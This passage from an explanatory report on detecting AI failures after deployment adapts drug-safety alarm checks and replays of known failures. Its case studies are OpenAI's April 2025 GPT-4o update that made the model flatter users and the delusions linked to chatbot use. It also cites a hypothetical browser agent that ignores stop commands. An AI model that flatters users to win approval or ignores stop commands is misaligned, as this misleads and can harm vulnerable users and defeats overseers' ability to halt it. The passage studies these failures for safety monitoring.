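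### After an alarm

An alarm shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation. The next steps deal with the other explanations.

| Step | What it can rule out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | Repeated reports of one event | Many events may share a cause outside the AI system |
| Look for publicity | A news story as the source of the excess | Publicity may have helped people recognise a real failure |
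| Check for a version change | A particular update, if the failures began before it | Someone may have made a change without recording it |
| Read the cases | User error and wrong codes | Reporters may have left out important details |
| Search the logs | A mistaken account of what the system did | The failure may leave no searchable trace |
| Try to reproduce the behaviour | A claim that the system cannot behave this way | A failed attempt proves little about a rare failure |
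| Convene experts | Causes that conflict with technical or medical knowledge | The experts may all lack the same information |
| Decide | Nothing | The decision may need revising |

The quickest checks come first because they can resolve an alarm within an hour. If three of the 11 browser reports were duplicates, eight of 18 would remain and the £69 would fall to about £12, far below the alarm level. It is better to remove duplicates before testing because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, sequential methods generally assume that data from earlier tests will not change.

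Excluding reports that arrived after a news story may leave too few to trigger an alarm. If the remaining reports don't trigger one, that is a reason to wait for more data rather than close the case.

The search for a version change has to include instructions and tools as well as the model. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer wrote that the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. Matching dates may identify the update without explaining the failure. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause of this failure was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone.

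Drug safety reviewers then ask whether the problem is new and whether the individual reports support it. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that a reaction's absence from the official product information does not prove it is new, partly because those documents are inconsistent. They consider the written narratives essential because they can show the order of events and the patient's medical history. For the browser agent, the narratives might show that eight users pressed the same button, which closed the window without stopping the agent.

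Logs can show whether the stop command reached the model. The developer can also search them for the same sequence in runs that nobody reported, to get a first idea of how common the failure is. An outside analyst depends on the developer for this step, just as METR needed OpenAI's agreement to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

A successful reproduction shows that the system can fail under known conditions, and engineers can then test a fix. An unsuccessful attempt is much weaker evidence that the system cannot fail that way. If an agent ignores one stop command in 1,000, an engineer who tries 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing the failure.

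Experts should include people who know the setting in which the harm occurs, such as psychiatrists for delusions. They should say which explanations remain and what evidence would distinguish them. The decision can be made before only one explanation is left. If switching off the browser tool for a week costs $100,000 and leaving a real fault in place would cost $2 million, switching it off is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above 5%. A permanent recall would require stronger evidence.

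### Replaying known failures

The most direct way to judge a warning system is to replay past failures through it. An analyst feeds in the old reports in the order they arrived, hides anything learned later and records when the system would have raised an alarm. The European Medicines Agency's study of 405 drug reactions did this for a single statistical test. A replay of a whole system would also include coding the reports, checking the alarms and deciding how to respond.

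The analyst should fix the codes, groups and alarm levels before starting the replay, because it is easy to find settings that catch a failure already known. The replay also needs periods and products with no known failure, so that the analyst can count false alarms. For each real failure, the analyst can use the dates of its start, first report, alarm and first action to separate the delay in noticing the problem from the delay in dealing with it.

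The result will still be somewhat flattering, since nobody can replay a failure that no one ever discovered.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the dates for the flattering update. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Dai and colleagues date the change somewhat earlier, to the third week of April. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. By OpenAI's dates, the first fix came about three days after the rollout began and the full reversal about five.

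That is fast, but OpenAI had received warnings before the launch. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, for some time, but the company's launch checks included no test for it. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided that these results outweighed the testers' doubts, and later said that launching was "the wrong call".

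The favourable user trial was weak evidence about this failure. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model may score well in a trial that measures whether users like it. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which OpenAI thinks helped to weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, the same kind of approval helped both to cause the problem and to hide it. The testers' comments were less precise but more independent of user approval.

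A replay that counted those comments as an alarm would show the problem being detected before launch. To know whether that rule is practical, OpenAI would have to check how often testers had made similar comments about updates that caused no trouble. But it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably. It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative warnings even when user trials look good, and plans to let volunteers try some updates first.

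A test that compared versions would have been most useful during the small user trial. Once nearly everyone had the update, too few users were left on the old version for comparison, and an analyst would have had to compare complaints with those from earlier weeks. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler described sycophancy tests he ran on ChatGPT after the rollback and asked what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had used them before the launch.

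### Delusions associated with chatbots

The delusions took far longer to draw an official response. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) replayed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum to see whether anyone could have detected people's growing emotional involvement with ChatGPT sooner. A program sorted the language of the posts into 64 features, such as login problems or gratitude towards ChatGPT. A sequential test raised an alert when a feature became more than 5% more common than when monitoring began.

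| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o discusses emotional reliance on the model |
| 20 October to 17 December 2024 | The replay raises an alert about using AI as a therapist or confidant |
| 5 March to 29 May 2025 | The replay raises an alert about spirituality and metaphysics |
| May 2025 | *Rolling Stone* reports on delusions linked to ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | An OpenAI post discusses how ChatGPT should handle users' emotional struggles |
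| October 2025 | OpenAI publishes rates of possible psychosis or mania among users |

The date ranges in the table mostly reflect how many features the analyst monitors. The earliest dates apply to someone who monitors only the relevant feature, and the latest apply to someone who monitors all 64 and corrects for it. The researchers picked the features by hand, knowing what had happened. An analyst without that knowledge would have had to monitor all 64 and would have received the alerts in mid-December and late May.

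The December alert would still have come more than four months before the press reports, but it concerned emotional reliance, not delusion. About a fifth of the posts that mentioned therapy but not companionship described ChatGPT's effect as positive. The alert about spirituality is closer to the eventual problem, but with the full correction it would have come only after *Rolling Stone* published its story.

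The results also depended on how well the program represented the posts. With the features it had learned by March 2023, no test for growth in posts about therapy raised an alert. With the next set, gratitude towards ChatGPT triggered an alert as early as 25 October 2024, but a safety team would be unlikely to treat that as urgent. Someone would have had to read the posts to learn which alerts mattered.

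Doctors' case reports were no faster. *You're Not Crazy*, an account of a patient who developed psychosis while using a chatbot, notes that cases had appeared in the media before the psychiatric literature. The patient had no history of psychosis but had several risk factors. In January 2026, UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* described the account as probably one of the first clinical reports of its kind. Chat logs, unlike a count of Reddit posts, could help show whether a chatbot started a patient's delusions, strengthened them or only recorded them.

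How long OpenAI took to respond depends on what counts as a response. Its post about sycophancy on 2 May 2025 mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance, but concerned an update the company had already withdrawn. If the August post counts as the first response to the wider problem, OpenAI responded about three months after the first press report and nearly eight months after the December alert in the replay. It published the rates of possible psychosis or mania in October.

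OpenAI may have noticed at least part of the problem much earlier. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2025 that the company had been "closely tracking" personal and mental health uses for about a year. If so, much of the delay came after detection. OpenAI would then have learned little from an earlier alarm on Reddit, though doctors and users' families, who had no access to the company's data, could have learned much more.
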